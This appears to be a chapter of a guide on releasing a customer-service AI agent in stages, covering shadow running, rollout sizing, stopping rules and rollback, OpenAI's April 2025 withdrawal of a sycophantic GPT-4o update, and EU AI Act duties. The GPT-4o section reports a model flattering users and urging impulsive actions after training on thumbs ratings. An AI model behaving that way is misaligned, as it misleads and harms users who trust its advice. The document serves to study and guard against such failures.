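In shadow running, the new agent receives live messages, but customers see only the old agent's answers. Staff compare what the two agents would have done. Shadow running uses current messages and records, so nobody has to reconstruct where a parcel was last Monday, as they would for a replay. It also shows how the agent performs when the order system is slow. When the Vietnamese bank's agent missed sanctions matches in shadow mode, the bank's normal process was still checking the same customers.

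A week of shadow running at the shop covers 140,000 conversations. If the two agents act differently in 2% of them, staff have 2,800 conversations to read, which takes about 93 hours at two minutes each. They can start with those where the agents would have refunded different amounts.

Shadow running can't show how customers respond to the new agent. If the new agent asks Marta for a photograph of her coat, she never sees the question, and her next message answers the old agent. Tools that change something also have to be mocked, or the shop would pay every refund twice. So staff still don't know what happens after the new agent issues a real refund.

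The next step is to give the agent a small share of customers, such as 1%, so that staff can see real replies, complaints and refunds. They should pick the customers at random, because a trial with volunteers or only on quiet nights would have a different mix of requests. They should also keep each customer with the same agent throughout the trial. A short trial will miss rare failures and anything seasonal, such as a sale weekend. It can also miss harm that takes time to appear. For example, a customer whose refund went to the wrong card may not notice until the statement arrives a month later.

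Staff can also limit the agent's permissions. For example, the agent could propose refunds for a clerk to approve, so staff can see what it would do with more authority before it can do much damage. At 1%, the agent handles 200 conversations a day. If a quarter involve a refund, approving them takes the clerk 100 minutes. At full release, approval would take 167 hours a day, so the shop would have to replace it with something like a $50 limit. But an agent that handles $50 refunds well may not handle $500 ones well, partly because larger refunds attract more fraud. A clerk who has approved 50 good refunds in a row may also stop reading them carefully. Staff should change the share of customers and the permissions at different times, so that they know which change caused a problem.

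Releasing the agent to more customers, perhaps 5%, 20%, 50% and then everyone, reveals rarer failures and problems that depend on scale. If somebody posts online a trick for getting a discount from the new agent, it will fail for most readers while 99% of customers still have the old one, but it will work for all of them at full release. Full release also removes the comparison group, so staff can't easily tell whether a rise in complaints comes from the agent or from a courier strike. Keeping 5% of customers on the old agent for a few more weeks preserves the comparison.

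### How long a stage has to last

Suppose a much larger service than the shop handles a million conversations a day, and its new agent has a fault that occurs once in 20,000 conversations. At 1% release, the agent has 10,000 conversations a day, so staff should expect half a failure a day. After d days, the chance that at least one has occurred is

1 − e^(−d/2)

Over six days, the expected number of failures is three, and the chance of at least one is 95%. A full release would have produced about 300 failures in that time.

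Those six days are enough only if monitoring catches every failure. If it catches half, staff need twelve days for the same 95% chance of detecting one, and about six failures will have occurred by then.

A larger share finds the fault sooner, but it also does more damage while people investigate. If monitoring catches everything, and staff take two days to confirm the problem and withdraw the agent, the numbers are:

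| Share of conversations | Time for a 95% chance of detection | Failures expected by then | Failures in the next two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 days | 3 | 1 |
| 10% | 14 hours | 3 | 10 |
| 100% | 86 minutes | 3 | 100 |

It takes about three failures to find the fault, whatever share of use the new system receives. A small share reduces the number of further failures before the company reacts, so it helps most when the company is slow to react.

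The shop can't copy these percentages. At 1%, it would need 300 days to reach the 60,000 conversations that the larger service gets in six days. At 20%, it would need 15 days. A small company should therefore base the length of each stage on the number of conversations it needs and accept that it will learn about very rare faults only after full release.

### Stopping rules, rollback and responsibility

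Staff should write the stopping rules before the first customer meets the agent. By the second week, somebody has usually announced the launch, and it becomes tempting to explain bad numbers away. Each rule needs a signal, a limit, an action and a person:

| Signal | Limit | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund paid to a stranger | 1 confirmed case | Switch off all refunds by the agent | Clerk on duty |
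| Complaints about wrong refunds | 17 in 10,000 conversations | Return to the old agent | Supervisor |
| Monitoring stops working | 1 hour | Return to the old agent | Engineer |
| Staff think the agent's manner is off | 2 people, independently | Hold the next stage and investigate | Head of finance |

The limit of 17 is based on the complaint rate the shop accepts. Suppose that is one such complaint per 1,000 conversations, or ten expected in 10,000. An agent at that rate has about a 3% chance of reaching 17, while an agent at twice the rate has a 78% chance. A limit of 11 would make the shop withdraw an acceptable agent 42% of the time, and a limit of 25 would catch the doubled rate only 16% of the time. Staff can act as soon as the count reaches 17, and checking it every hour doesn't cause extra false alarms, because the count never goes down.

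Rolling back to the previous version works only if the old agent is still available and can read whatever the new one has written, such as notes on a customer's account. The engineer should try a rollback during a quiet hour and time it. A rollback doesn't undo refunds or promises the new agent has made, so the shop needs a list of the customers that agent served and has to decide whether to honour its mistaken promises.

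One person on duty, including at weekends, should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. Restarting it should require a second signature. If the stop proves unnecessary, the shop spends a few days with an agent it already knows, which usually does much less harm than leaving a fault running until Monday.

### Turning an incident into a test

Suppose that on the ninth day a customer returns a lamp that she paid for partly with a gift card. The agent correctly sends half the refund to the gift card, but the card expired last month and the money is lost. The supervisor pays her and has clerks take over all gift-card refunds.

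Staff then write the incident up as a scenario with a valid return, a mixed payment and an expired gift card. They confirm that the current agent fails it, then save it and a few variants as regression tests to run on every later version.

The mistaken assumption behind the failure matters more than the single case. The team had listed "gift card" as a payment method and assumed that any payment method can receive a refund. To correct this, the team adds a factor for the state of the payment method, with values such as working, expired, cancelled and closed. Staff then also test closed bank accounts, which no customer has complained about yet. A team that skips this step can fix one case after another and still be unprepared for the next variation, as may have happened with Waymo's cars and closed freeway lanes.

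Staff can also use the incident to estimate what share of failures the monitoring catches. If they search the logs and find four more refunds to expired cards that nobody had noticed, monitoring caught one in five. Five cases give only a rough estimate, but at that detection rate, a stage that needs six days with perfect monitoring would need 30.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went undetected in several kinds of test.

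The update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The evidence before release was mostly favourable:

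- Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few testers' impressions. It went ahead with the release because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

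Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its written description of how models should behave, has a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore required its models to avoid sycophancy but had not made this a release test.

A bigger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because people often like agreeable answers and the test counted part of the fault as a success. Thumbs ratings were both a training reward and one of the A/B measures, so training and testing could miss the same faults. The shop would have the same problem if it judged its agent by customer satisfaction alone, since an agent that approved every refund would score very well. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over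 time.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Staff monitored the results for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

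ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed a very large number of people. A slower rollout might not have revealed the problem before full release, because the A/B test had already reached some users without revealing it. But if complaints made the problem obvious, releasing to 5% of users for a few days might have produced enough of them with a twentieth of the exposure.

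OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence against release is only qualitative. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates with volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

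The commitment to block launches on qualitative evidence is probably the most useful of these because it lets testers stop a problem nobody has learned to measure. It will also delay some good updates, since experts can be wrong about what feels off. Willison (2025) had found the company's first explanation thin but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. However, the second explanation includes no numbers for the A/B test or for how many testers had doubts, so outsiders can't judge how strong the warning was.

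### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these practices compulsory for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement. The shop's agent probably wouldn't count. The dates changed in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act:

| Situation | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test against measures and thresholds fixed in advance | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
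| Trial with real people before release | Get a plan approved, obtain consent and keep results reversible | 2 August 2026 |
| After release | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| After a serious incident | Report it to the authorities | 2 August 2026 on paper |

*Article 9* of the EU AI Act requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". It doesn't set the thresholds, so a provider still has to do a calculation like the ones for the shop. *Article 72* requires a written plan for monitoring after release, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for it. *Article 73* gives providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident.

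The last two start dates are "on paper" because the amendment postponed only part of the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the delay is limited to Chapter III, and the monitoring and reporting duties are in another chapter. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, so it is unclear whom those duties bind before December 2027. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. That gives companies a reason to release early and then avoid large changes, even when an incident suggests one is needed.

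The rules for trials come closest to a staged release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, which includes the 2026 changes, a provider must submit a plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. A trial can last six months and be extended once, by up to six more. After a serious incident, the provider must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the trial. It must also have a procedure for recalling the system promptly. The 2026 changes extended these trials from the listed uses to AI in many regulated products, and a new Article 60a lets member states allow them for further products, including machinery.

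A trial that meets the conditions doesn't legally count as putting the system on the market. A 1% release that doesn't meet them presumably would, so the release requirements would apply even if the company called it a test.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate reporting duties. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes a two-day deadline for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The reports also cover relevant patterns from monitoring, which can include near-miss data.

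### The objection that staged release tests on the public

A customer in the 1% group takes a risk that helps protect the other 99%, usually without knowing it. If the system issues the wrong refund, the company learns from the error at that customer's expense. Critics can reasonably call this an experiment on people who did not agree to take part.

A full release would expose everyone to the same fault, but companies can also test more before release. If 20 hours of work on gift-card orders would have revealed the problem, customers lost money because the shop chose to save those hours. Companies can defend a staged release by comparing it with a full release only if a reasonable amount of testing would have missed the fault.

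Asking for consent addresses part of the objection. For the EU's trials, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61* lists what participants must know beforehand, including the purpose and expected length of the trial, their right to refuse or leave without giving a reason, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. The shop could do something similar with a notice that the agent is new and a button to reach a clerk. But people who agree may differ from those who don't. If most of those who agree are regular customers, the trial will reveal little about first-time buyers. Consent also doesn't cover other people the system affects, such as someone waiting for a gift or a pedestrian near a driverless car.

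Another reply is that the company can repair the harm. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* requires that people be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions, and makes the provider liable for damage under the ordinary liability laws. The shop can correct a wrong refund in a day if somebody notices it. This reply is weaker for a general assistant. Nobody can reverse the effects of flattering advice on someone who has already quit a job because of it, and OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

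Limiting exposure reduces the harm, but whether that is enough depends on how serious each failure is. In the example of the million-conversation service, staff should expect three failures in six days at 1% exposure. The company can repay all $120 and apologise if each failure costs a customer $40, but three expected deaths would be an unacceptable way to find the fault, however small the share of users. A company that can't rule out a fatal failure by other means should withhold the permission that makes it possible, or keep a person in control who can step in before anyone gets hurt.
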